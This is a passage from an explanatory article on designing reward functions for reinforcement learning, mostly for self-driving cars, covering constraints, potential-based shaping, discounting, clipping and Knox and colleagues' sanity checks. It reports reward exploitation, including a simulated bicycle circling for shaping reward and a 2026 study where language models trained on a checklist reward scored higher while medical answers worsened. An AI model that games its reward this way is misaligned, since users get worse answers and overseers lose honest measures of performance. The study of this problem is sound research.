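With a limit of one hard stop, steady driving is best in both cities. A penalty can give the same result, but the right size depends on the roads. It must be between 2 and 16 minutes per hard stop in city 1, and between 5 and 10 in city 2. If a designer chooses a penalty of 3 minutes in city 1, the car will obey the limit there but break it in city 2. With a penalty of 12 minutes, the car will drive steadily in city 1 but crawl in city 2.

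Algorithms for such problems commonly give each cost a weight $\lambda_k$ and solve

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k} \lambda_k \big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big).$$

During training, the penalty weight $\lambda_k$ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. The agent still learns from a weighted penalty, but the algorithm finds the weight from the limit the designer sets.

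*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis et al., 2021) proposes constrained reinforcement learning as a way for engineers to state how an agent should behave, and tests it in two simulated environments, Arena and OpenWorld. Each cost is 1 on steps where an unwanted event happens and 0 on all others, so an engineer can think of a limit as how often the event may happen. Some other work requires the agent to stay within its limits during training as well, which matters if it learns on a real road. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024), a thesis that covers this method and several others, concludes that no single approach suits every application. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares what other formal languages for objectives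 can express.

A limit makes sense when a law or contract sets the number and doing better than required has little value. It suits crashes less well, because a policy that crashes on 0.1% of trips gets no credit for beating a limit of 1%. If the limit is on crashes per trip, a car can also lower its rate by adding short, easy trips. For crashes, a penalty based on the stakeholders' attitude to risk seems a better starting point, with a limit added if a regulator requires one.

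### Can non-experts write a reward function?

Stakeholders could also write the objective themselves. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people without AI expertise specify objectives better with rewards or with goals. In the study, a goal was a list of facts that must be true at the end, and a reward function was a table of scores for taking a given action while a given fact is true.

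In the main experiment, 15 people recruited online watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a battery-powered car collecting and dropping off a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward function that would produce the behaviour. The researchers checked each goal against a list of correct facts, and checked each reward function by computing the best policy under it. Another 15 people saw finished goals and reward functions, and picked which of three videos showed the behaviour each would produce. Of the 30 participants, 21 had never taken an AI course. Two smaller follow-up experiments changed the writing task.

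| Task | Participants | Responses per method | Correct goals | Correct reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the objective | 15 | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Write it, with videos that also show facts becoming false | 5 | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Write it, with scores for facts alone | 15 | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predict the behaviour | 15 | 45 | 93% | 91% |

Rani and colleagues had expected goals to do best. In the main experiment, however, people often listed facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it had put down by the end. No final state could satisfy such a list. When new videos showed which facts became false, most goals were correct, so the poor first result was probably due more to the display than to any difficulty with goals.

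The scoring also slightly favoured reward functions over goals. A reward function counted as correct if the behaviour in the video was among the best available, even if other behaviours tied with it, whereas a goal with a missing fact counted as wrong. Even a table of zeros would count as a correct reward function, because it makes every behaviour equally good. Four of the 45 reward functions in the main experiment allowed ties. Counting those four as wrong lowers the share of correct reward functions from 47% to 38%, which is still about twice the share for goals.

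Participants in the main experiment took about 80% longer to write rewards than to specify goals. They rated the mental demand at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and most (87%) found goals easier to specify.

These tasks had six or seven facts, four or five actions and no randomness. Participants only had to reproduce one behaviour they had just watched, so the study doesn't show whether they could rank failures or decide how much risk is acceptable. Booth and colleagues' participants, most of them doctoral students, often got a reward function wrong when the agent could loop and the task involved randomness. Passengers would therefore probably struggle to set a crash penalty. They could more plausibly name the outcomes they care about, answer questions about pairs of trips, and check a short reward function that someone else has written.

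## May the reward used in training differ from the real objective?

A reward function that only measures outcomes can be hard to learn from. If a car receives 10 for arriving, a large penalty for crashing and nothing otherwise, an agent that starts by steering at random may crash thousands of times before it first arrives. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the same problem in robotics, where a reward for completing the task can be well aligned but too rare to learn from, while extra terms speed up learning but may bias the objective. Designers are therefore tempted to train the agent on a reward that differs from their real objective, and researchers disagree about whether they should.

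### Two views of what a reward is for

Knox thinks the reward used in training generally shouldn't differ from the real objective. His rule that rewards should measure outcomes follows Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's on reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto add that a designer who knows something about how to do the task should build that knowledge into the agent's starting policy or its starting estimates of return.

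Knox and colleagues defend the rule with an argument about trade-offs. Suppose the objective includes fuel and collisions, weighted as the stakeholders would weight them. If the car burns a little more fuel to avoid a collision, it makes a trade they would accept. Now suppose the designer adds a reward for staying in the centre of the lane. The car can then gain reward by holding the centre while a cyclist wobbles towards it, which the stakeholders would not want. The better the algorithm optimises, the more of these unwanted trades it will find.

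Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, take the other side (Barto is the same Barto). They start from animals, which enjoy play and exploration although neither directly produces offspring. Evolution presumably made these activities rewarding because animals that enjoyed them did better in the end. An engineer can likewise look for whatever reward makes a given learner succeed. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward design problem as

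$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle} \big[ F(h) \big].$$

Here A is the agent, including its learning algorithm and settings, and $R_A$ is the set of reward functions it could use. The designer draws an environment E from a distribution P, lets the agent learn there with reward function r, and records its whole history h. The task metric F scores that history. The best reward function is the one with the highest average score. Since $R_A$ includes a reward function that uses F itself as the reward, the best one scores at least as high on average.

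One test case was the original version of Hungry-Thirsty, with a 6×6 grid and a single lifetime of 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 3,240 reward functions, and the best, in the same order as before, was [-0.05, -0.01, 1, 0.5]. It beat every reward function that depended on hunger alone. Its most important feature was the 0.04 gap between the rewards for being hungry and thirsty and for being only hungry, which gave the agent a reason to drink before it had learned that drinking makes eating possible. When the reward for quenching thirst was too large, agents spent their time at the water and ate too little.

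The winning function still penalizes every hungry step, so an agent can't gain by standing at the water. The best policy is probably the same as under the task metric, and the improvement came from faster learning. Reward functions that gave a positive number for being fed and 0 otherwise did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect this was because the agent's estimates of return started near zero, so untried actions never looked better than familiar ones. A small penalty for hunger changes that, but so would higher starting estimates, which Sutton and Barto recommend.

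A stronger case for changing the reward comes from agents with permanent limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird that looked for worms in three dead-end corridors. Each time the bird ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. In one experiment, the bird could see a worm only when standing on it and could not remember which corridors it had just checked. The designers' objective was the number of worms eaten. Over 200,000 steps, a bird trained on that objective ate about 2 worms, while one that moved at random ate about 1,200. With an added bonus for actions it had not taken recently, the trained bird ate about 14,900. A bird that could keep track of where it had looked ate about 23,000.

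In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The bonus helped at intermediate planning depths, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning would have. When the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, the bonus gave no benefit. Sorg and colleagues conjecture more generally that an agent without limits would never need a reward different from the designer's.

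Both camps keep a fixed measure of success that nobody may adjust to suit the agent. Knox's list of safe ways to shape a reward includes the arrangement the formula describes, in which an outer algorithm that uses the unshaped objective controls the learner's training reward. The camps differ on what the training reward must preserve. Knox wants it to rank policies as the true reward does, or at least to have the same best policy. Singh and colleagues allow any ranking, as long as the agent trained on that reward scores well on the fixed measure.

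The second standard is weaker in two ways. First, the formula contains A, so a new algorithm or learning rate requires a new search. Sorg and colleagues found that reward functions tuned for one small grid worked well in another, but they used the same agent in both, and Booth and colleagues' rankings barely held when the settings changed. Second, the search has to measure F accurately. Test trips can miss rare crashes, so a search through thousands of reward functions could easily pick one that causes them.

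### Shaping that leaves the ranking alone

There is a way to give an agent hints without changing which policies are better. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, such as minus the number of blocks left to the destination. When the agent moves from state s to state s', the shaping reward is

$$f(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

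The agent gains when it moves to a state with higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over a trajectory that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_{T+1}$, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \big( \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \big) = \gamma^{T+1} \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The intermediate terms cancel, because each step adds a term that the next step subtracts. If the potential of every final state is 0, the sum reduces to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. This kind of shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return from a given start by the same amount, which preserves the order of policies and of gambles. For the same reason, it doesn't affect the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

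Suppose a car is 60 blocks from its destination, the reward is 10 for arriving and −50 for crashing, and there is no discounting. When the car laps a city block, two sides bring it closer to the destination and the other two take it farther away.

| Behaviour | True return | With 1 per block closer | With change in Φ, final Φ left as it is | With change in Φ, final Φ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
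| Arrives directly | 10 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Stays parked until the day ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Drives 100 laps until the day ends | 0 | 200 | 0 | 60 |
| Crashes one block short | -50 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Rewarding an agent for each block it moves closer to its goal can make circling the best behaviour. In lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) quotes a case from 1998 in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards a goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

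If the car loses reward for moving backward, it gains nothing by circling. But in the fourth column, crashing one block short still returns more than staying parked, because the car keeps its reward for 59 blocks of progress. The last column is the only one where all four returns equal the true return plus the same constant, 60. A designer who writes a progress term but overlooks how episodes end can therefore prevent circling and still train a car that crashes too readily.

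With discounting, a lap earns some shaping reward but leaves the total unchanged. Suppose γ = 0.99, each step covers one block, and a car is 5 blocks from its destination. A lap earns about 0.197 in shaping reward, but it also delays the remaining shaping reward by four steps, which reduces its value from 5 to 4.803. The total is 5 with or without the lap. If the designer leaves γ out of the formula and rewards only the change in Φ, the same lap earns 0.04 when its first two sides lead towards the destination, and the two effects no longer cancel.

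If rewards are not discounted, the result also requires every policy to be certain to reach a terminal state eventually. The potential must stay fixed and depend only on the state, although Knox lists extensions to potentials that depend on the action or change during training. Ng and colleagues also prove that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, a shaping reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result by identifying every change to a reward function that preserves the optimal policies.

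None of this guarantees faster learning, which depends on the potential. A poor potential can lead the agent to choose bad actions for a long time. The ideal potential is the expected return of the best policy from each state, which nobody knows in advance, so designers use a guess. In Ng and colleagues' grid world, where each move gives a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, the guess was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) instead uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential. The designer no longer has to guess, but the potential changes as the agent learns, so the argument above for fixed potentials does not cover it.

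Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose estimates start at the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping reward instead. So for an agent that keeps a table of estimates, potential-based shaping is equivalent to following Sutton and Barto's advice. Setting the starting estimate for every state is harder with a neural network, so shaping may be more practical there.

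Evidence from complex tasks is fairly modest. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared potential-based terms with ordinary shaping for a humanoid robot. The potential-based terms made learning only marginally faster, but they were much less sensitive to how they were scaled and so easier to tune.

### Keeping the two rewards apart

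Knox recommends writing an aligned reward function first and adding a shaping reward, if the agent needs one, as a separate function. The agent trains on the sum, but the designer plots the true return and the shaped return separately during training. If both rise, the shaping reward is probably helping. If the shaped return rises while the true return stalls or falls, the agent is collecting shaping reward at the expense of the task, which the designer would not see with a single combined reward.

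The plot is also an easy way to test potential-based shaping. Without discounting, the gap between the two returns should be the same for every trajectory from a given start, so any variation suggests a mistake in the code, such as a nonzero final potential. The plot may not show a change in very rare events, such as crashes.

Published work on driving rarely separates the true reward from the shaping reward. Of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 used shaping and another 2 arguably did. The shaping terms rewarded driving near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles or steering straight. One term penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. The reviewers examined 8 of the 13 papers closely. None described its true and shaping rewards separately or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Two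 acknowledged using shaping, and one of these reported that its cars took poor racing lines partly because the reward function encouraged them to stay in the middle of the track.

Only 3 of the 8 papers reported returns. When a paper reports frequent collisions and no returns, a reader can't tell whether the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or maximised it by colliding.

Designers can also phase out the shaping during training. Knox and colleagues suggest this for the crash penalty, because an aligned penalty can stop an unskilled agent from learning. Suppose the reward is 10 for arriving and -999,990 for crashing. A car that crashes on one trip in five then has an expected return of about -200,000 for driving and 0 for staying parked. It will learn to stay parked, which is the right decision for a car that drives so badly but leaves it no chance to improve. At that crash rate, driving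 beats parking only if the penalty is below 40. The limit rises to 990 when the car crashes on 1% of trips, and to 9,990 at 0.1%. The designer can therefore start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

Once the penalty reaches its full size, the car is training on the true objective. But if training stops soon afterwards, the car may still drive as it learned to under the smaller penalty, so the last stage needs to be long enough for the behaviour to settle. If the car never drives well enough to justify risking the full penalty, it should go back to staying parked, and the designer has to accept that result.

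Fading out the shaping reward suits an agent held back by inexperience, but not the bird in the corridors, which needs its bonus for as long as it cannot remember where it has looked. Sorg and colleagues point out that some limited agents do best by exploring forever. The designer of such an agent can either improve it or keep the extra reward permanently and judge the result only by the true objective. For a car that carries passengers, adding memory seems the better option.

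### Discounting as a change of objective

A designer who keeps the shaping reward separate from the true reward can still change the task through the discount factor. Knox distinguishes the problem's discount factor, which determines how to calculate the return when judging a policy, from the algorithm's, which is a setting like the learning rate. Designers usually set the algorithm's factor to 0.99 or less to make learning more stable, but the further it falls below the problem's factor, the more the quantity the agent maximises differs from the stated objective.

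His smallest example has a single decision. At a junction, the agent chooses between a left loop, which gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and a right loop, which gives 0 and then 2. Both loops return to the junction, and this repeats forever. One lap is worth 1 on the left and 2γ on the right, so the right loop is better if γ is above 0.5 and the left loop is better if γ is below 0.5, even though the rewards are the same in both cases.

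Designers can see how far ahead an agent effectively looks by calculating how long a reward takes to fall to 10% of its value. If each step lasts Δt seconds, this takes

$$\Delta t \times \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln \gamma}$$

seconds. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the answer is 2.2 seconds at γ = 0.9, 22.9 seconds at 0.99 and about 230 seconds at 0.999. At 0.99, missing a motorway exit two minutes ahead counts for about six millionths of its full cost, so the car has almost no incentive to get into the right lane early. The length of a step matters just as much. If an engineer halves it to 0.05 seconds and leaves γ at 0.99, the 22.9 seconds become 11.5, and the objective has changed without anybody touching the reward function.

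Knox's advice not to discount in tasks that end applies only to the discount factor in the problem definition, so the learning algorithm may still use one. Singh and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, made a similar separation: their agents learned with γ = 0.99, but the fitness score counted all the food eaten, undiscounted. If the true reward has its own function, the designer can easily calculate the true return without discounting and use whatever discount factor the algorithm needs for the shaped return.

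Discounting seems hard to avoid in a task with no end, such as running a taxi service indefinitely, because undiscounted returns could grow without limit. But Knox, drawing on a 2019 paper by Naik and colleagues, describes a problem with discounting in such tasks. If the agent's neural network can't represent the optimal policy, the best policy it can represent may depend on the starting point, so there may be no single policy for the agent to aim at.

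Simulators can introduce a similar error when they cut an episode short. After the car arrives or crashes, nothing more can happen, so the algorithm should count future reward as 0. If the simulator stops a drive after 1,000 steps only to save time, the algorithm should add an estimate of the reward the rest of the trip would have earned. Otherwise the car learns that being halfway to its destination at step 1,000 has no value.

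### Clipping

Some algorithms clip each reward to a fixed range, often -1 to 1, before the agent learns from it. This keeps very large rewards from destabilising a neural network, but Knox warns that it can undo the effect of a carefully chosen penalty. When the car gets 10 for arriving and -999,990 for crashing, driving scores higher on average than parking only if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 100,000. Clipping changes those rewards to 1 and -1, so driving scores higher as long as the car crashes on fewer than half its trips.

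Dividing every reward by 999,990 would also bring them into the range and keep the ranking. But the reward for arriving would then be about 0.00001, which may be hard for a neural network to distinguish from zero. A designer could instead raise the crash penalty in stages or choose an algorithm that handles rewards of very different sizes. In either case, the designer should check the rewards after all preprocessing, since the agent learns from those values.

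## How can a reward function be tested before any agent is trained?

A reward function gives a return to any trajectory, even one that no agent has produced. The designer of a reward function for a self-driving car can therefore make up a few drives, add up the rewards for each by hand, and see whether the totals rank the drives sensibly. Knox and colleagues use this idea in their eight "sanity checks" for reward functions, which they tried on published work on self-driving cars.

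| Check | Sign of trouble | What a failure means | Needs a trained agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour instead of measuring outcomes, with no good argument that this is safe | Flaw | No |
| Preference mismatch | People agree that one trajectory is better, but the reward function disagrees | Flaw | No |
| Undesired risk tolerance | The reward function accepts a level of risk that people would not | Flaw | No |
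| Learnable loopholes | A trained agent misbehaves in a way that the reward encourages | Flaw | Yes |
| Missing attributes | The reward function ignores an outcome that matters | Flaw | No |
| Redundant attributes | Two or more terms measure the same outcome | Warning | No |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward function to improve an agent's performance | Warning | No, only the design history |
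| Incomplete specification | The description omits the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode or the length of a step | Warning | No |

These grades are from the 2023 journal version. In an earlier version, Knox and colleagues treated missing attributes only as a warning. The stricter grade makes sense when stakeholders clearly care about an outcome, because a reward function that ignores it will rank some trajectories wrongly. But there is no agreed list of what a driving reward must include, so whether an attribute is missing is often a matter of judgement.

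All the checks except the one on trial and error apply equally to a reward function learned from human preferences or demonstrations.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from respected venues that focus on driving. They picked 10 for close study. Only one of the 10 had fully described its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and step length, so they wrote to the authors for the missing details.

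### Comparing two drives

The preference test takes four steps:

1. Choose two trajectories that all the stakeholders would rank the same way.
2. Write down the reward at each step of both.
3. Add up each column.
4. Check that the better trajectory has the higher return.

Knox calls this the most powerful method he knows for finding misalignment. In his lecture, he applies it to a car that receives 1 for each step of progress and -1 for a crash. A car that advances for four steps and crashes on the fifth has a return of 3, while one that never moves has a return of 0, so the reward function ranks the crash above staying still. One pair ranked in the wrong order is enough to prove that the reward function is flawed, whatever algorithm the designer plans to use, but it doesn't show how much harm the flaw will do.

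Knox and colleagues used published reward functions from 10 papers to compare a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with staying parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the papers; in the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

| Task | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
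|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among pedestrians | -2,342 | -120 | -31 |
| Crossing a junction | -10.1 | -1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | -50 | 1,225 |
| Standard tasks in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Following route commands in a town | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Motorway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Town driving with a motion planner | 175 | -3,711 | 550 |
| Town driving with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
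| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(For the first task, the article prints a crash return of -515.71. The reward function that it lists gives about -2,342, and only that figure leads to the risk tolerance it goes on to report.)

In six of the seven failures, a car that crashes halfway gets about half the return of one that arrives, so the crash penalty has almost no effect. These reward functions give the car points at every step for speed or distance, and those points far outweigh a single penalty. The CARLA reward function gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, which the car regains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. The one for town driving with traffic lights gives up to 1 point for every tenth of a second at the right speed and subtracts 1 for a crash.

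When the reward grows with distance, longer routes need a larger crash penalty to pass the test. At 1 point per metre, the penalty for a crash halfway along the route must exceed 500 points on a 1 km route and 5,000 on a 10 km route. A designer should therefore run the test on the longest route the car will drive.

The reviewers had to guess some of the inputs, such as a route length of 1 km where a paper gave none. They invite readers to try other values and expect the conclusions to stay the same, which seems right for most of the seven. In town driving with traffic lights, for example, staying parked scores higher only if the crash happens within the first 2.6 seconds.

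All nine reward functions rank arriving highest, and a crash stops the car from collecting more reward, so an agent that can learn to drive well still has a reason to do so. The flaw matters when the agent can't drive well. If the brakes are certain to fail halfway, the car should stay where it is, but under seven of these reward functions it would earn more reward by setting off.

### Indifference points

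Passing the preference test is a low bar. The running example, with its returns of 10, 0 and -50, passes it and still approves of a car that crashes on every tenth trip. To find out how much risk a reward function accepts, the designer needs three trajectories: a safe one, B, that the agent can always choose, and the two possible results of a gamble, a bad one, A, and a good one, C. The indifference point is the probability of success, p, at which the gamble is exactly as good as playing safe:

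$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A).$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{G(B) - G(A)}{G(C) - G(A)}, \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G(B) - G(A)}{G(C) - G(B)}.$$

The second form is easier to interpret. It divides the loss from a failure by the gain from a success, both measured against playing safe, which gives the number of successes needed to make up for one failure. For the car, a crash loses 50 and an arrival gains 10, so five arrivals make up for one crash. This gives the familiar p = 5/6, or one crash in six trips.

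The same formula gives the penalty for any level of risk the stakeholders choose. For one crash in 100,000 trips, the crash return is -999,990.

Few people have a feeling for crashes per trip, so Knox and colleagues convert the result into kilometres per collision:

$$\left( \frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5 \right) \times \text{length of a successful trip}.$$

The extra 0.5 accounts for the half trip the car covers before it crashes. If each trip is 10 km, a crash return of -50 makes one collision every 55 km acceptable, and a crash return of -999,990 makes one acceptable about every million kilometres.

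Only two of the nine published reward functions have an indifference point, because the other seven score even a certain crash above staying parked. In the junction task, a crash scores 9.1 less than waiting and a crossing scores 1.8 more, so about five crossings make up for one crash. The route is about 20 metres long, which puts the indifference point at one collision every 0.11 km. The reward function for driving among pedestrians is the strictest of the nine, with an indifference point of one collision every 1.02 km.

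For comparison, Knox and colleagues used US collision rates by age group. They also roughly estimated the rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, assuming that a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 makes a collision 37 times as likely. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of these drunk teenagers. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as they do and still be acceptable, which implies that they drive roughly 2,000 km per collision.

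One of the nine reward functions comes from a racing video game, and the reviewers say nobody should judge it by real-road safety standards. Of the other eight, six fail the preference test, and none of the eight requires safer driving than the drunk teenager's.

The comparison with human drivers is rough in other ways. The human figures include only collisions reported to the police, and the two routes are short stretches around a junction or bend, where a collision is presumably more likely than on an average kilometre of road. But even if a car met only one such stretch per kilometre, the two reward functions would accept a collision about every 5.6 km and every 26 km. The better one would still accept collisions about 80 times as often as the drunk teenager has them, so the conclusion holds.

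A designer can also use the human figures to set a rough target. American society allows sober 16-year-olds to drive but forbids drunk driving, so the risk it tolerates presumably lies between the risks posed by these two groups. That range is wide, and stakeholders may well want a self-driving car to be safer than a teenage driver.

Some stakeholders may say that no number of completed trips could justify a death. They then have no indifference point, and no finite crash penalty can represent their view. Most people who hold this view still travel by car, so a designer could ask them about small risks instead.

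### Time limits and waiting

An indifference point depends on details that papers often leave out. In the junction task, the car loses 0.01 for every fifth of a second, and an episode lasts at most 20 seconds, so a car that waits for the whole episode loses 1. The same paper has a version with a poor view of the traffic and a limit of 60 seconds, where waiting loses 3. If crossing still takes four seconds, about two successful crossings make up for one crash, compared with five under the shorter limit. Although the rewards are unchanged, the longer limit means that crossing can score better than waiting even with a much higher crash rate.

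At this rate, waiting 200 seconds earns the same penalty as a collision, so with no time limit, crashing would eventually score better than waiting. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes this problem using a car stuck behind an obstacle that doesn't move. A designer who tests only short episodes won't see the problem, so it is worth calculating how long the car would have to wait before a crash scored better.

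### Do large penalties teach a car not to move?

A crash penalty of a million can teach an inexperienced driving agent to stay parked, which might seem a good reason for researchers to keep crash penalties small.

Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start training with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty in stages, as described earlier. They also point out that a penalty lenient enough for a beginner will be too small for a better driver. Suppose the car with a crash return of -50 becomes an excellent driver, then faces fog so thick that it would crash on one trip in ten. It would still set off, because driving has a higher expected return than staying parked.

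This answers the objection only as far as the definition of the task is concerned. The article reports no experiment on whether cars can learn well in practice from a reward function that passes the checks, and it leaves demonstrating this to future work. Until someone does so, a designer should expect a realistic crash penalty to make training harder.

### Missing attributes

In the running example, any drive that arrives gets a return of 10, even if hard braking has made the passengers sick. A simple way to look for attributes missing from the reward function is to take a good drive, spoil one thing about it and see whether the return falls.

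Knox and colleagues found that each of the 10 reward functions lacked at least one of the eight attributes on their list. Most included some measure of time, collisions and progress. They call this exercise highly subjective because one attribute can partly stand in for another. For example, the reward function for driving among pedestrians penalises acceleration and time, which together may roughly account for fuel. Penalising acceleration also partly covers comfort, but it misses the fright caused by late braking.

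Abouelazm and colleagues found similar gaps in a later, partly overlapping set of papers. Nine left out comfort, and the reward functions in the review consistently left out fuel efficiency and other costs. Reward functions that included collisions often gave them all the same penalty, so a scrape at low speed counted the same as hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

A designer can add what is missing from the reward function. If the list of missing items would be too long, the designer can instead penalise the agent for changing its surroundings, which is known as *impact regularisation*. Knox and colleagues warn that impact regularisation has some of the same problems as shaping. A car that avoids disturbing anything might not pull over for an ambulance if that meant driving across a lawn.

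### Redundant attributes

The opposite mistake is to count an outcome twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward function that penalizes both collisions and repairs to the car, so a crash that damages the car incurs both penalties. Simply removing one would leave a gap, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers wear from rough driving.

Suppose a collision does \$10,000 of harm, including \$2,000 of damage to the car. If the collision penalty is 10,000 and the repair penalty is 2,000, the total penalty is 12,000 because the repairs are counted twice. The solution is to split the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other property, and repairs, and then delete the repairs part, since the repair penalty already covers it. This reduces the collision penalty to 8,000.

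Shi and Knox's graph method, described earlier, can remove this kind of overlap before the designer sets any weights. If it drops repairs because collisions and rough driving already cover them, the weights on those two must include the cost of repairs.

Overlap can also make it hard to tell what a reward function will encourage. The reward function for following route commands subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and 100 for every tenth of a second in the oncoming lane. A car that swerves into an empty oncoming lane for one second to avoid a pedestrian therefore loses 1,000 points, ten times the penalty for hitting them. Swerving can still score higher because a collision ends the drive, and the car earns up to 600 points per second at 60 km/h. But if the trip has less than about a second and a half left after the swerve, hitting the pedestrian scores higher. No single term looks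 absurd, so the designer would notice the problem only by adding up the rewards for both trajectories.

The advice on driving rewards is inconsistent. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a penalty for collisions and a continuous penalty for risky driving, such as a short time to collision. Under the eight checks, the risk penalty would probably count as shaping, and it partly measures the same danger as the collision penalty. It may well help a car learn, but a designer who wants it should put it in a separate shaping reward.

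### Uses outside driving

The same calculations apply to tasks other than driving. Knox and colleagues give the example of a video game in which the player can finish a level immediately or go after extra points and risk running out of time. If finishing immediately returns 100, finishing with the extra points returns 150 and running out of time returns 0, the indifference point is a 100/150, or two in three, chance of finishing with the extra points. The designer can then decide whether a player who fails one time in three is too reckless.

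Nobody appears to have applied the full list of checks in another field, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a very similar test of a reward for language models that answer medical questions. A second language model marks each answer against a checklist, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. Before any training, the researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in specific ways and recorded how the reward changed.

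| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | -0.4 |
| Recommend a risky test that the patient doesn't need | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | -0.9 |

Deleting the most important advice from an answer had no clear effect on the reward, because paraphrasing alone changed it by about 1 point. An answer that lost that advice but named one extra item could score about 6 points higher than the original.

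The results of training were broadly in line with these figures. A small model's score on this type of checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on criteria written by doctors and kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers had chosen edits that mirrored what trained models do, so this wasn't a blind prediction. Still, the test needed no training run, and a designer could have run it beforehand.

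Unlike comparing two unrelated trajectories, editing one thing at a time shows which part of the reward is responsible for a change in score. It is also a quick way to test a repair. When the researchers grouped the criteria so that an answer earned credit only if it met a whole group and avoided a stated failure, the needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points instead of raising it by 0.3. Deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 points, which suggests that the repair was incomplete.

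### What the checks can miss

Each check compares trajectories or outcomes that somebody has thought of. Suppose the designer of the running example has set the crash return at -999,990 and confirmed that arriving, parking and crashing all rank correctly. The reward function counts only the car's own crashes, so the car could make itself safer by crawling along the motorway, even if drivers behind it collide as they try to avoid it. No preference test will include a drive like that unless somebody writes it down. The large penalty worsens the problem because it gives the car an incentive to reduce its own risk almost regardless of the harm to others.

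Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive method for validating reward functions other than the eight checks, but they consider it impractical to verify by hand that a reward function never encourages bad behaviour in a task as complex as driving. They suggest starting from software that automatically generates critical traffic situations. Such software could produce drives that a designer would never have imagined, but people would still have to judge which drives are better. Most existing tools also need an agent to test, because they look for situations in which a particular agent fails.

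*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim et al., 2025) goes further and argues that a reward function can be judged only through the policy it produces. In the paper's setting, a health programme has limited help to give, and a language model compares reward functions meant to direct that help towards, for example, young mothers with low incomes. Who actually gets help depends on who else needs it and how each person responds, and the reward function alone doesn't contain that information.

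Designers can't always predict the best policy from the rewards, but they can still test a reward function before training an agent. A reward function that scores a crash higher than staying parked is wrong whatever policy the agent learns. In a small enough model of the task, a designer can also compute the best policy directly, as Booth and colleagues did for Hungry-Thirsty, and observe its behaviour. That can expose a failure nobody had listed, provided the model includes whatever makes the failure possible. For example, a simulated motorway with no other drivers would never reveal the problem with the crawling car.

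## How can the degree of a reward function's alignment be measured?

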